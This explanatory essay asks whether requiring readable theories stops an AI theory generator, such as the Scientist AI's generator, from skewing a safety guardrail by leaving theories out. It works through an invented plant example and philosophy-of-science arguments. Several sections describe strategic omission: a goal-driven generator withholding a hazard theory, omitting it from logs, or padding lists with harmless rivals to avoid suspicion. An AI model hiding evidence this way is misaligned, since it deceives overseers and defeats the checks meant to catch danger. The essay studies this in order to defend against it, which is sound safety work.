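# Whether human-readable theories stop an AI theory generator from steering answers by omission

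## How leaving out a theory changes an AI's answer

A theory generator is the part of an AI system that proposes explanations for data. In several recent designs it works alongside an estimator, which assigns probabilities to theories and to statements about the world and produces the system's answer. The split appeals to safety researchers because the generator can be inventive, and even unreliable, as long as the estimator weighs its proposals fairly. But the estimator can weigh only the theories the generator proposes. The generator can therefore change the answer by leaving a theory out, without making any false statement, and this influence is called the omission channel.

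One possible remedy is to require the generator to write its theories in a form people can read, so that a reviewer can approve, question or reject them. Readability helps reviewers check the theories the generator includes, but its effect on the theories left out is harder to say and depends on how the two parts work together.

### The generator and the estimator

The most developed version of the split is the Scientist AI, a proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and collaborators for a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into a "world model", which generates causal theories from observations, and an "inference machine", which uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues,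 2026) revises the design and calls the two parts the Explainer and the Predictor. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), a non-technical overview, calls them the generator and the estimator.

The parts' roles changed a little along with their names. In the 2025 version, the world model proposes whole causal theories and supplies their weights, and the inference machine learns partly from synthetic examples that the world model produces. The 2026 Explainer's only role is to propose a small set of statements whose truth nobody has observed directly, such as possible causes of an event, and sometimes a structure connecting them. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is, and the system averages over several such sets. The Predictor can also answer in a single pass without consulting the Explainer, in which case there is no list at that moment from which anything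 could be missing. Whenever the system averages over explanations, the generator determines what goes into the average.

Omissions matter most when the system acts as a guardrail, a check on another AI's proposed actions. In the 2025 design, the estimator gives the probability that a proposed action leads to harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold. The 2026 design withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with withholding it.

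None of this can be tested on a finished Scientist AI yet, because none exists. LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing it, is still building and evaluating the components. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources for that work. The design is also not typical of AI systems for science. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), current systems usually score hypotheses by task-specific rules or experimental results rather than maintaining probabilities over competing hypotheses.

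*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes a small working system similar to an AI theory generator, in which an agent must discover a hidden rule about visual scenes. A language model writes candidate rules in ordinary language, a program version of each rule predicts which scenes fit, and the agent gives more weight to rules whose predictions match the labels it has seen. The agent keeps a pool of 25 rules and labels a new scene by averaging over them. A rule left out of the pool has no effect on the answer, even if it would have predicted the labels well.

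### Averaging over theories

These systems weigh theories using Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a prior, which is its plausibility before the data are considered. The Scientist AI's prior favours short theories by halving a theory's prior for every extra bit needed to write it down. Each theory also has a likelihood, which is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Multiplying each theory's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, which is each theory's weight after the data are considered.

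The rescaling makes each theory's weight depend on which other theories are included. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, a successful prediction raises a theory's probability when the observation was more probable under that theory than under its alternatives. Removing an alternative changes the weights of the remaining theories, even though those theories and the data stay the same.

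To answer a question, the estimator averages the theories' predictions, using the posterior as weights:

P(harm | data) = P(A | data) × P(harm | A, data) + P(B | data) × P(harm | B, data) + …

with one term for every theory on the list. Bengio and colleagues chose averaging for the sake of caution. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well and only one of them implies that an action is dangerous. Ordinary training may settle on either, and if it settles on the reassuring one the danger drops out of sight. An average keeps the danger in the answer, at half weight. This protection works only if the alarming explanation made it onto the list.

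### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent running an industrial plant asks to put a new additive into the cooling system, and the guardrail must estimate the chance of a serious leak. Three theories fit what is known about the additive. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Chance of a leak | Share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the additive is inert | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1% | 0.6 points |
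| B: it slowly corrodes the pipes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2% | 0.5 points |
| C: it attacks the seals in older joints | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 60% | 9.0 points |

Each posterior is the product of prior and likelihood (0.060, 0.025 or 0.015) divided by the sum of the three products, 0.100. The last column adds up to 10.1%, which is above the 5% threshold, so the guardrail blocks the action.

Now suppose the generator never proposes C. The products for A and B are the same as before, but they sum to 0.085, so A's weight rises to about 0.71 and B's to about 0.29. The average falls to about 1.3%, and the guardrail approves the action.

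A reviewer who looks into the decision finds two theories in plain English, each with a sensible account of the data and a fair estimate of the risk it implies. No sentence is false, and the 1.3% is correct if the reviewer takes it as the chance of a leak given that either A or B is true. The mistake is treating the list as complete, an assumption that nobody had to write down.

The shift equals the missing theory's weight multiplied by the gap between its prediction and the average of the rest, here 0.15 × (60% − 1.3%), or about 8.8 percentage points. Leaving out an improbable theory can therefore change the estimate a lot if its prediction is far from the others' predictions. If A and B keep their relative proportions, C needs a weight of only about 6.3% to raise the estimate to the threshold. Leaving out A instead of C would raise the estimate to about 24%, so a generator could also use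 omission to get a harmless action blocked.

An omission can also affect which evidence the system collects next. Suppose the old joints would probably fail a pressure test if C were true, but pass it under either A or B. The test is worth running if C is on the list. If the list has only A and B, which give the test the same odds, no result could change the weights, so there is no reason for a system that chooses experiments by how much it expects to learn from them to run this one. The agent in *Playing ZendoWorld* works in roughly this way. A language model writes candidate scenes after seeing the currently leading hypotheses, and the agent selects the scene with the highest expected information gain. A theory that goes missing early may stay missing because the system never runs the tests that could support it.

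### Innocent and strategic omission

Most omissions are probably innocent, meaning that the search did not find the theory. Some of these are unavoidable because the space of possible theories is far too large to search fully. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The searcher can measure the height of the current spot and guess from the terrain where other peaks might be, but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) starts from the same difficulty. Its generator is a language model, and the paper treats each hypothesis as a draw from the probabilities the model implicitly assigns to hypotheses. Theories to which the model assigns a low probability will seldom come up, however well the data would support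 them.

Current AI systems sometimes miss the mechanism that best accounts for the observations they are given. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested how well AI agents propose mechanisms to explain scientific observations. On one of the benchmark's measures, the best agent, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol with a set of scientific skills, scored 22.7 points below a reference hypothesis on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. Stronger models have appeared since, and a low score can reflect a wrong mechanism as well as a missing one, so this is only indirect evidence about omission.

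As a partial fix, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every scientific theory that people have already proposed. This would solve the problem of neglected textbook theories, but not of theories that no one has thought of yet.

An omission is strategic when leaving out a theory serves a goal that the generator has acquired. The worry comes from implicit agency, the 2026 paper's term for goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. Bengio and colleagues cite documented deception and self-preservation in existing AI systems as a reason to take it seriously. Their safeguards concentrate on the estimator. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the generator need not meet the same high safety standards, since a neutral estimator can evaluate misleading or self-serving arguments afterwards. It is reasonable to hope for this when the generator has made an argument, but it is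 less clear how it applies when the generator has left a theory out.

The 2025 paper defends against hidden agendas inside theories by giving longer theories a lower prior. Writing an agenda into a theory makes it longer, and ten extra bits cut its prior by a factor of 1,024. Leaving out a theory adds no bits, so this defence does not prevent omission. The training objective discourages omission by pushing the generator to cover all the plausible theories, but with finite computing power this pressure is weak in regions that training has not explored.

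A reviewer cannot tell from a single list whether C was left out strategically or innocently, because A and B look the same either way. A difference could emerge over many decisions, since strategic omissions should cluster where leaving out a theory changes the outcome in the generator's favour. Innocent omissions have no reason to cluster there, but they need not be random. A search that favours short and familiar theories will tend to miss unfamiliar hazards, and that pattern could look suspicious even with no goal behind it.

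### One theory in three readable forms

A human-readable format is a requirement that theories take the form of natural language, logic, equations or short programs that a trained person can follow. Both Scientist AI papers adopt something like it. A stock example, which the 2025 paper also uses, concerns wet grass, and a small theory about it could take any of these forms:

- **Natural language:** The grass is wet if it has rained or the sprinkler has run, and otherwise it is dry.
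- **Causal graph:** rain → wet grass ← sprinkler
- **Equation:** W = max(R, S), where W, R and S stand for wet grass, rain and sprinkler, and each is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not.

The forms differ slightly because the graph shows only which causes affect the grass, while the sentence and the equation also show whether either cause is enough by itself.

A subtler kind of omission keeps the theory on the list but removes one of its causes. In the example, suppose it rains on 20% of nights and the sprinkler runs, independently, on 30%. The grass is then wet on 44% of mornings, and someone who sees wet grass should put the chance that it rained at about 45%. Without the sprinkler, the equation becomes W = R, which implies that it rained whenever the grass is wet. A reviewer could catch this, since one wet morning after a night without rain refutes the equation.

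Suppose the generator replaces the sprinkler with random noise, so that W = max(R, N), where N is 1 on 30% of nights for no stated reason. This theory fits every record of rain and wet grass as well as the full one, and it gives the same 45% chance that it rained. In words, it might read "rain wets the grass, which is sometimes wet for other reasons", which is true. It goes wrong only when somebody learns that the sprinkler was broken last night. Under the full theory, wet grass now means that it certainly rained. The shortened theory has no variable for the sprinkler, so its answer stays at 45%.

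Omitted causes are the more natural risk in the 2026 design, where the Explainer proposes small sets of statements and every variable in a causal model may have its own noise terms. Bengio and colleagues reduce this risk slightly with a rule that when a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the statements it considers. In the plant example, if an engineer's report had warned about the seals, the Explainer would have to consider whether the warning was true when answering a question about that report. The rule would not help with a hazard that no one had mentioned.

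### What it would mean to close the channel

"Closing" the omission channel with readable theories could mean different things. The strictest meaning is that omissions become impossible, so every theory that could change a decision reaches the estimator. In the plant example, that would mean catching any theory like C with a weight above about 6.3%, and any theory with a weight above about 3.8% that makes a leak certain. Mechanically listing all the theories that a fixed grammar allows is an attempt at this.

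A weaker aim is to make omissions detectable. The generator could still leave C out, but a reviewer or an automatic test would notice before the action went ahead. The reviewer might only need to see that neither A nor B has anything to do with the seals and ask why, without having to come up with C. Readability is usually meant to serve this weaker aim, in the hope that people who can follow the theories on a list will also see what the list fails to cover.

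Omissions could also become harmless, so that the decision is still acceptable even though a theory is missing and no one notices. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the guardrail's threshold. At 1%, the guardrail would block the additive whether or not C is listed, but it would also block it if A and B really were the only candidates, and a plant run this way might never change anything. Less crude methods include reserving some probability for theories nobody has listed and relying on an estimator neutral enough to correct for a poor list. The 2026 paper's safety theorem is relevant to the second of these.

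How well these measures work depends on why the generator leaves theories out. A reviewer who spots nine in ten accidental omissions might spot far fewer strategic ones, because a generator with a goal could come to omit the theories whose absence reviewers don't notice.

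## The case that readable theories expose what is missing

People who want AI systems to write readable theories mainly argue that a system's goals and mistakes are harder to conceal when it has to give its reasons in terms people can follow. They rarely present readability as a solution to omission. The argument can be extended to theories the generator leaves out, but only if something leads a reader from the listed theories to the missing ones.

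### What the Scientist AI texts claim

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues make it a core safety requirement that people understand why the system produces a given statement or decision. They expect its theories to be readable largely because of how the system weighs them. The prior gives more weight to short theories, and limited computing power favours theories whose consequences are easy to compute. For example, quantum physics covers large molecules in principle, but the calculations are infeasible, so the system would come to rely on the approximate theories that chemists use. Theories that are short and easy to apply tend to resemble those of human scientists, which state a few causes and effects in words or equations.

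Each theory would be a sparse causal model, a graph in which every statement depends on only a few direct causes. Some links might need a complicated formula, but a reader could examine each link separately, which isn't possible with a single large neural network. The system would first give a summary, and a person or another AI could then ask it to justify any part in more detail, as scientists do when they review each other's work. This is a design goal that nobody has yet demonstrated at scale, and according to the paper, many of the estimator's answers would remain uninterpretable.

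In the LawZero overview, Fornasiere and colleagues say that the generator draws out causal claims that were only implicit in the estimator and writes them in a form people can inspect. Predictions then have to pass through this causal model, which they call an information bottleneck. The system uses the same words in many contexts, which is meant to keep their meanings fixed. The overview expects this arrangement to make goals "harder to hide, and easier to discover should they exist", but this refers to goals the estimator might have picked up, not the generator's.

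Bengio and colleagues make the most specific claim in the 2026 paper, where they discuss eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it believes. They argue that if the Explainer gave a plausible rationale that didn't support its conclusion, the Predictor would assign inconsistent probabilities to the statements in it, which training penalises. They conclude that an explicitly agentic explanation, one that involves pursuing a goal, should appear in the Explainer's trace. The trace is the set of statements behind an answer, and people can audit it. The claim covers only knowledge that the model can put into words, and they acknowledge that the wider problem is not fully resolved.

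All these claims are about what the system writes down. A generator that leaves out theory C, the seal theory in the cooling-system example, has not written anything agentic, and its statements about A and B can be consistent. The 2026 paper comes closer to addressing omission when it suggests inspecting samples from the Explainer to test its assumption that good explanations will usually include facts about the world as well as records of who said what. Someone inspecting the samples would notice if the factual statements were missing, because they would know to expect them.

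A reader generally needs an expectation of this kind to notice an omission. It can come from the reader's own knowledge, the data or the format of the theories.

### Comparing the list with known rivals

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the Explainer to a scientist proposing a theory. Colleagues usually respond to such a proposal by asking about other explanations they know of. A reviewer can do the same with a generator's list of theories. An engineer who has seen additives damage rubber seals would look for that hazard among the theories about the cooling system and find it missing.

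The engineer has to understand the list to do this, because a familiar theory may appear in unfamiliar words. "The additive shortens the life of elastomer parts" would count as theory C even though the word "seal" isn't in it, so a reviewer who only searched for that word would wrongly report theory C as missing.

No single reviewer has to know every rival theory. The plant's operator could send the list to a chemist, the maintenance crew and the company that made the seals, and only one of them would need to spot the gap. Giving the system every theory scientists have proposed would fill some of the same gaps, but the maintenance crew may know things that nobody has published, such as which joints still have their original seals.

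Readable lists are also useful after a decision. If the seals fail a year later, investigators can check whether any theory on the list mentioned them. Over many decisions, such checks would help show whether omissions occur mostly where they serve one of the generator's goals. By then, though, some of the harm would already have happened.

Reviewers can notice that a theory is missing only if they already know it. They would be best at spotting the omission of rival theories found in textbooks and worst at spotting the omission of hazards that are new to everyone, which is where an AI scientist would be most valuable.

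### Data that no listed theory explains

A reader can notice that a theory is missing without knowing what it is, if the data include something that the listed theories can't explain. Suppose the plant ran a small trial of the additive, and afterwards the seals in two of the older joints were soft. The table combines invented probabilities for this result with the earlier evidence.

| Theory | Chance of soft seals | Weight without C on the list | Weight with C on the list |
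|---|---|---|---|
| A: the additive is inert | 0.002 | 55% | 3% |
| B: it slowly corrodes the pipes | 0.004 | 45% | 2% |
| C: it attacks the seals in older joints | 0.300 | not listed | 95% |
| **Estimated chance of a leak** | | **1.5%** | **57%** |

The trial would be decisive if C were on the list. Because C is missing, the leak estimate only rises from about 1.3% to 1.5%, and the guardrail still approves the additive. A reader can't tell from the 55% and 45% weights that anything is wrong, because the weights always add up to 100%, however badly the theories fit.

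A person reading the two theories could see the problem, because neither gives any reason for a seal to soften. A program could also flag the low probabilities in the second column, but a low probability alone doesn't show that something is missing, because any detailed record is improbable under every theory, including the true one. For instance, the exact sequence of a thousand temperature readings would have a tiny probability even under a perfect theory. Someone who understands the theories is better placed to tell this sort of detail from an observation that needs a cause.

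This only works if the missing theory has left some trace in the data. In the original example it had not, since A and B both fitted the evidence slightly better than C. Even when there is a trace, people can often stretch a listed theory to cover it. For example, the operator might blame the soft seals on a bad batch of rubber and keep theory A.

### Empty places in the periodic table

If the items on a list have to follow a pattern, the pattern can show that one is missing. The best-known example is the periodic table, although it arranges chemical elements rather than theories. In *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements* (1871), Mendeleev described a table in which atomic weight increases along each row and elements in the same column, or group, have similar chemical properties. An element's properties can therefore be estimated from those of its neighbours in the row and group.

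Zinc, with an atomic weight of 65, belonged to the second group. The next heaviest element then known was arsenic, at 75. Arsenic behaves like phosphorus, so it went in the fifth group rather than in the third with aluminium, where weight alone would have put it. That left the places in the third and fourth groups empty. Revealing these gaps took both rules, because arsenic directly follows zinc in a list ordered only by weight, and families sorted only by resemblance have no fixed number of members.

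Mendeleev called the two missing elements eka-aluminium and eka-silicon. He placed a third, eka-boron, between calcium (atomic weight 40) and titanium (48), so he expected its atomic weight to be about 44. He estimated densities and the behaviour of compounds in much the same way. Chemists found all three elements within 15 years.

| Empty place | Predicted atomic weight | Element found | Modern atomic weight |
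|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | 68 | Gallium (1875) | 69.7 |
| Eka-boron | 44 | Scandium (1879) | 45.0 |
| Eka-silicon | 72 | Germanium (1886) | 72.6 |

Mendeleev also used the table to choose between hypotheses about a known element, which is closer to what a theory generator does. Chemists had measured how much indium combines with a given amount of oxygen, but the atomic weight they calculated from this depended on the formula they assumed for its oxide. One formula gave a weight of 38, but potassium already occupied that place. Another gave 76, but the second group had no room for it. A third gave 114, which fit an open place between cadmium at 112 and tin at 118. Mendeleev also rejected the heavier possibilities and settled on 114.

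Before the periodic table, chemists had "no special reason to expect the discovery of new elements", as Mendeleev recalled in an 1889 lecture also titled *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*. Readers of a free-form list are in the same position. If someone deletes gallium from an alphabetical list of the elements, the list still looks complete, as does a plain-English list of theories when a generator leaves out theory C. The table could also show where nothing was missing. Mendeleev used it to argue that no element could lie between silver and cadmium, and a free-form list gives no grounds for such a conclusion.

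The table's gaps were not always reliable. Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, counts five successes that Mendeleev mentioned without much explanation, in addition to the three famous ones. Another five predictions failed because they fell among the rare-earth elements, where the table's pattern broke down. Stewart attributes these failures to a single mistake.

The noble gases are a more serious problem for the argument because the whole group was missing from the table. A reader could see an empty place within a column, but nothing showed that an entire column was missing. Astronomers had already seen a line in the sun's spectrum that matched no known element, and some scientists attributed it to a new substance called helium. In the 1889 lecture, Mendeleev thought it more likely that a familiar element was producing the line under conditions nobody had reproduced on Earth. Helium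 turned out to be real, and he later added the noble gases to his table.

### Empty places in an AI's theories

A format for AI theories could have empty places too. For the cooling system, the operator could require every theory to include a form with a row for each component on the plant's parts list, where the generator would have to state what the additive does to that component. Under theory B, the row for the pipes would read "slow corrosion". If the row for the seals were blank, a reviewer would see that nobody had considered them, without having to think of theory C.

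The generator could avoid the blank by writing "no effect" next to the seals. But that would be a claim about the world, so the estimator could assign it a probability and an engineer could test it. The form would have turned an omission into a statement that might be false, and the Scientist AI is much better equipped to deal with false statements than with omissions. This is probably the best argument for readable formats as a defence against omission, but it depends on the format also having fields that must be filled in.

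It also matters who chooses the rows. Mendeleev relied on atomic weights and chemical behaviour, which he could not change. The parts list similarly comes from the plant, not the generator. A generator that chose its own rows could leave out the seals, and the form would still look complete. A parts list can also be too narrow, as Mendeleev's columns were. It would not prompt anyone to ask about a reaction between the additive and something else in the water.

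The Scientist AI's format is looser than this. A causal graph can show that rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, but it has no blank space for a cause that nobody mentioned. There are two partial exceptions:

- **Claims in the record:** The 2026 rule about claims that appear in a question creates a required place, and anyone reading the trace could check whether the Explainer had filled it.
- **Noise terms:** A theory that says the grass is "sometimes wet for other reasons" has marked a place where a cause has no name, and a reader can ask what the other reasons are.

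Elsewhere in the graph, readers would have to ask for themselves what else could cause each effect. That question is easier to handle one link at a time, but whether people actually ask it needs to be tested by experiment. Critics argue that people cannot discover what is missing from a list by reading it.

### The cost of unreadable theories

Omissions could be even harder to find if theories were not readable. Bengio and colleagues allow that a theory could in principle specify a trained machine-learning model, though they call this a last resort because such a theory would not be compact. If A and B were both large neural networks that nobody could interpret, reviewers could still run them and compare their predictions, but they could not compare the explanations behind those predictions with anything else.

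An engineer who knew that additives can damage seals could not tell whether any of the networks already allowed for this. If the trial produced soft seals, the reviewers could measure each network's prediction error, but they would not learn what kind of cause was missing. They also could not look for a row on seals and find it blank.

Reviewers would also struggle to judge how many different explanations a list included. Ten networks with different parameters might all model the additive as harmless for the same reason, so they would amount to one theory. The repetition would be obvious if the theories were written in plain English.

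## The reply that readers cannot see what is absent

### Two generators, one list

Suppose operators at three plants each ask a different generator about the cooling-system additive, and all three generators print theories A and B in the same words. The first plant has only new joints, so the seal theory doesn't apply and the list is complete. The second plant has old joints, and its generator looked for further theories and found none. The third plant also has old joints, but its generator found theory C and withheld it.

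A reviewer who judges by the list alone has to give all three plants the same verdict. If the reviewer approves the additive, two of the plants will use one that damages their seals. If the reviewer rejects it, the first plant can't use an additive that would do it no harm. Writing the lists more clearly doesn't help, because it improves all three in the same way.

Telling the three cases apart therefore requires information from outside the list. The methods of noticing a gap that seemed promising earlier all rely on such information, whether it is an engineer's memory of damaged seals, a trial that left two seals soft, or the plant's own parts list. People need readable theories to make these comparisons, but a reviewer who has never heard of an additive damaging rubber, and who has no trial results or parts list, can understand A and B perfectly and still approve.

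A reviewer who has noticed the gap can tell the second generator from the third only with evidence about the search, such as a log of every theory the generator considered. But a generator that withholds a theory from the list might also leave it out of the log.

### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar problem, in which scientists rather than an AI come up with the theories. Scientists often use inference to the best explanation, in which they collect candidate explanations, rank them by how well they explain the evidence, and conclude that the winner is probably true. In 1989, Bas van Fraassen objected that the ranking only shows that the winner beats the other candidates, which may all be false. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes his point that believing the winner takes "a step beyond the comparative judgment",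 because it requires a prior belief that the truth is probably among the candidates.

Adding "none of the above" to the candidates doesn't solve this. Suppose you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A burglary would explain all of this. Denying that there was a burglary explains nothing, because it offers no other cause. Jellema points out that even a story about dancing aliens would explain the mess better than the denial. Ranking candidates by how well they explain the evidence will therefore never favour "none of the above", however probable it is.

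Peter Lipton, a philosopher who defended inference to the best explanation, suggested that the best available explanation should also be good enough in its own right. This requirement would help when every listed theory is poor, but it doesn't help here because A and B both fit the plant's records well.

Lipton also replied that scientists rank new theories using background theories they already accept, so they couldn't rank reliably unless many of those older theories were roughly true. The older theories won earlier rankings, so the earlier lists must often have included roughly true theories. Someone who grants that scientists are good at ranking theories therefore can't also maintain that they are very bad at thinking of true ones.

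This is a fair reason to trust a list that chemists draw up themselves, at least in a field where their background knowledge is sound, but a weaker reason to trust a generator's list. A good track record can show that a generator is skilled at finding theories, but not that it reports every theory it finds.

### The theory Darwin missed

Kyle Stanford gave the bad-lot objection a historical basis. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported well and that later scientists adopted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and one of his main cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity.

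Darwin called the theory pangenesis. According to Novick and Scholl's *Presume It Not*, it held that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing and gather in the reproductive cells. Offspring inherit them, and the active ones direct growth while others lie dormant. This explained why children resemble their parents, why some traits skip generations and how some animals regrow lost limbs. It also explained how parents could pass on characteristics they had acquired, which Darwin believed they did.

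In pangenesis, the parent's body shapes the child's body. Darwin missed the possibility that both bodies develop from the same inherited material, as they do in modern genetics:

- Pangenesis: parent's body → gemmules → child's body
- Common cause: parent's body ← hereditary material → child's body

Darwin had trouble with this idea even when his cousin Francis Galton sent him a version of it. In a letter of 3 November 1875, Galton proposed that the reproductive cells form as early as any other part of the body, not from particles that collect later. He described the parent's body as only "a sample of that which is of primary importance". He still allowed that a few particles from the body might occasionally reach the reproductive cells, to explain rare cases in which acquired characteristics seemed to pass on.

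Galton also sent a proof of his full essay. Darwin replied on 7 November 1875 that it was "excessively difficult to understand" and complained that terms such as "stirp" and "sept" were undefined. He asked where, on Galton's theory, the innumerable gemmules in a male's reproductive cells came from, so he was still looking for the particles of his own theory. He also disagreed with Galton on the science, because he was attributing more and more to the effects of use and disuse.

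This is discouraging for anyone who expects readers to notice missing theories. One of the best-informed readers of his time had the alternative in writing and could understand only parts of it. He would have been even less likely to notice its absence from a list. But Galton's jargon was partly to blame, so the episode also shows why it matters that theories are easy to read.

Novick and Scholl agree that Darwin missed the alternative, but deny that biologists in general were misled. Darwin was privately confident in pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it tied many facts together, but did not believe it because nobody had independent evidence that gemmules existed. The botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns in the theory: the gemmules themselves, two kinds of affinity they were supposed to have, and their ability to multiply. According to Novick and Scholl, biologists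 have long asked for evidence that a cause exists and can produce its effects, in addition to considering how much it would explain.

Neither critic needed a better theory to object. Reviewers could protect themselves in the same way, by demanding independent support for the listed theories. The plant's operator would then not accept that the additive was inert just because this fitted the plant's records, and might soak samples of the plant's materials in the additive. If the samples included rubber from the old joints, the test would reveal the danger even though nobody had thought of theory C. But the operator would have found the danger by soaking the samples, not by reading the theories, and would have missed it if the only sample was pipe metal.

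### What a comparison leaves unknown

The argument can also be put in terms of probability, without relying on historical cases. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, starts from the total probability of the evidence, which is the number that Bayes' rule divides by. For a theory h and evidence e, it is:

P(e) = P(h) × P(e | h) + P(not h) × P(e | not h)

The theory's posterior is the first product divided by this total, so it can be high only if the second product is comparatively small. But "not h" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. The philosopher Wesley Salmon considered it hopeless to estimate how probable the evidence would be under all of them, since that would mean predicting the future of science. He proposed comparing only the known theories. Rowbottom objects that this gives no reason to think any of them is close to the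 truth. People who trust the theory that does best in the comparison need to explain why unknown alternatives would not change its probability much.

In the additive example, A is 2.4 times as probable as B whether or not the list includes C. But the guardrail has to estimate the chance of a leak, which depends on the weights themselves.

In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff works out how far this could limit confidence in a theory, using a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. If there is probably an unknown theory at least as plausible as the best listed one, the catch-all should be at least as probable as the best listed theory. Suppose the catch-all and the best theory have a probability of 30% each, and two other listed theories have 20% each. If evidence rules out those two, the best theory rises to 30/(30 + 30), or 50%. It can't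 rise further without evidence against the catch-all, which is hard to find because nobody has stated the theories it covers. Whether anyone can give the catch-all a sensible probability at all is a separate problem.

Ruhmkorff doubts that this ceiling applies everywhere. He thinks Stanford's cases show at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when they exist, not that such alternatives probably exist in a given field. There is also no dependable way to tell which fields have the problem. Scientists' feeling that they have considered every possibility is a poor guide because it has often been wrong, and the mistakes of nineteenth-century theorists of heredity are hard to apply to modern genetics, a very different science.

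Ruhmkorff's reply is a substantial answer to Stanford, who argues against believing that our best scientific theories are true. It is a much weaker defense of readable formats, because reviewers need to notice plausible alternatives where they exist, and Ruhmkorff allows that people may be bad at this.

He also explains why making a list complete by definition doesn't help much. "The earth's rotation fully explains the sun's apparent motion" and "the earth's rotation does not fully explain it" together cover every possibility. But the second statement could be true in many ways, which imply different things about what astronomers should observe. Similarly, a generator could add "or the additive does some other kind of damage" to theories A and B. The list would then be logically complete, but an engineer would still have no reason to look at the seals.

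### What an unsuccessful search shows

The most hopeful reply is that failing to find alternatives is some evidence that few exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) point out in *The No Alternatives Argument* that physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which is part of the standard account of how particles get their mass. The physicists were confident that experiments would confirm it because they believed nothing else could account for the data.

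The paper proves that a failed search raises the probability that a theory is adequate, meaning that its predictions hold up, under these assumptions:

- Having more alternatives never makes it harder to find one, and never makes it more likely that the theory in hand is adequate. In at least some cases, having more makes a real difference to both.
- A more difficult problem never makes it easier to find an alternative, and the difficulty is independent of how many alternatives exist.
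- If we already knew how many alternatives existed, the failed search would tell us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.

The result holds even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as this isn't certain. But the increase may be small. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search also supports the idea that the problem is too hard for the people searching, and may support it more strongly. Tushar Menon argues that the increase is significant only if one starts from implausible probabilities for the number of alternatives. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid answers that the necessary probabilities are reasonable in a successful research field.

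A formula from Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, shows how much an unsuccessful search can achieve:

P(no rival exists | none found) = 1 / [1 + (1 − s) × (1/p − 1)]

Here a rival is a serious alternative that the evidence supports equally well. p is the probability, before the search, that no rival exists, and s is the search's sensitivity, the chance that it would find a rival if there were one. In Dellsén's example, p is 0.2 and s is 0.9, so a search that finds no rival raises the probability that none exists from 20% to about 71%. A sensitive search can therefore make it likely that a theory has no rivals even if this seemed unlikely at first. Dellsén expects sensitivity to depend on how hard the subject is, how many scientists are looking, how skilled and open-minded they are, and how long they have looked.

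Both arguments take it for granted that the searchers report what they find. A reviewer doesn't see a generator's search, only its report. If the generator withholds a share w of the rivals it finds, the chance that an existing rival reaches the list falls from s to s × (1 − w). Putting this lower number into the formula, with the other figures from Dellsén's example, gives these results:

| Chance that the generator withholds a rival it has found | Chance that an existing rival reaches the list | Probability that no rival exists when the list shows none |
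|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 71% |
| 10% | 81% | 57% |
| 50% | 45% | 31% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% |

The second row also applies to a reviewer who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the generator withholds every rival. That suspicion removes more than a quarter of the increase in probability from the search. In the last row the probability is back at its starting value of 20%, so the absence of rivals provides no evidence. The proof by Dawid and colleagues no longer applies to the generator's report in that case, because the report looks the same however many alternatives exist.

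A short list can even be a bad sign. Suppose a generator lists many far-fetched rivals when an additive is safe but few when it is dangerous. Reviewers who knew this would treat a short list as a warning. This breaks the proof's last assumption, because the report would still carry information about the danger after reviewers had learned how many alternatives existed. A generator that anticipated this suspicion could avoid it by adding a few harmless rivals to every list.

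Better searching doesn't solve this, because a more capable generator with more time would have a higher s but could have the same w or a higher one. A second search by someone who doesn't share the generator's goals would help more. An honest searcher who would find an existing rival only half the time, and who found none, would raise the probability from 20% to 33%, slightly more than the 31% from a much more thorough generator that withholds half of what it finds. Another copy of the same generator would be a poor choice for the second search because it might withhold the same theories.

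### When "something else happened" is a reasonable doubt

Reviewers who can't name a missing theory might still object that there could be one. Criminal courts face this objection when a defendant claims that something else happened but doesn't say what. Jellema argues that this possibility creates reasonable doubt only when there is good reason to suspect that a plausible scenario is missing, because nobody can rule out every alternative. For example, the police may have investigated only one suspect, or the prosecution and the defence may both tell stories with illogical jumps in time. The court should then acquit, even if the prosecution's story is better than the defence's, because it can't justifiably conclude that guilt is highly probable.

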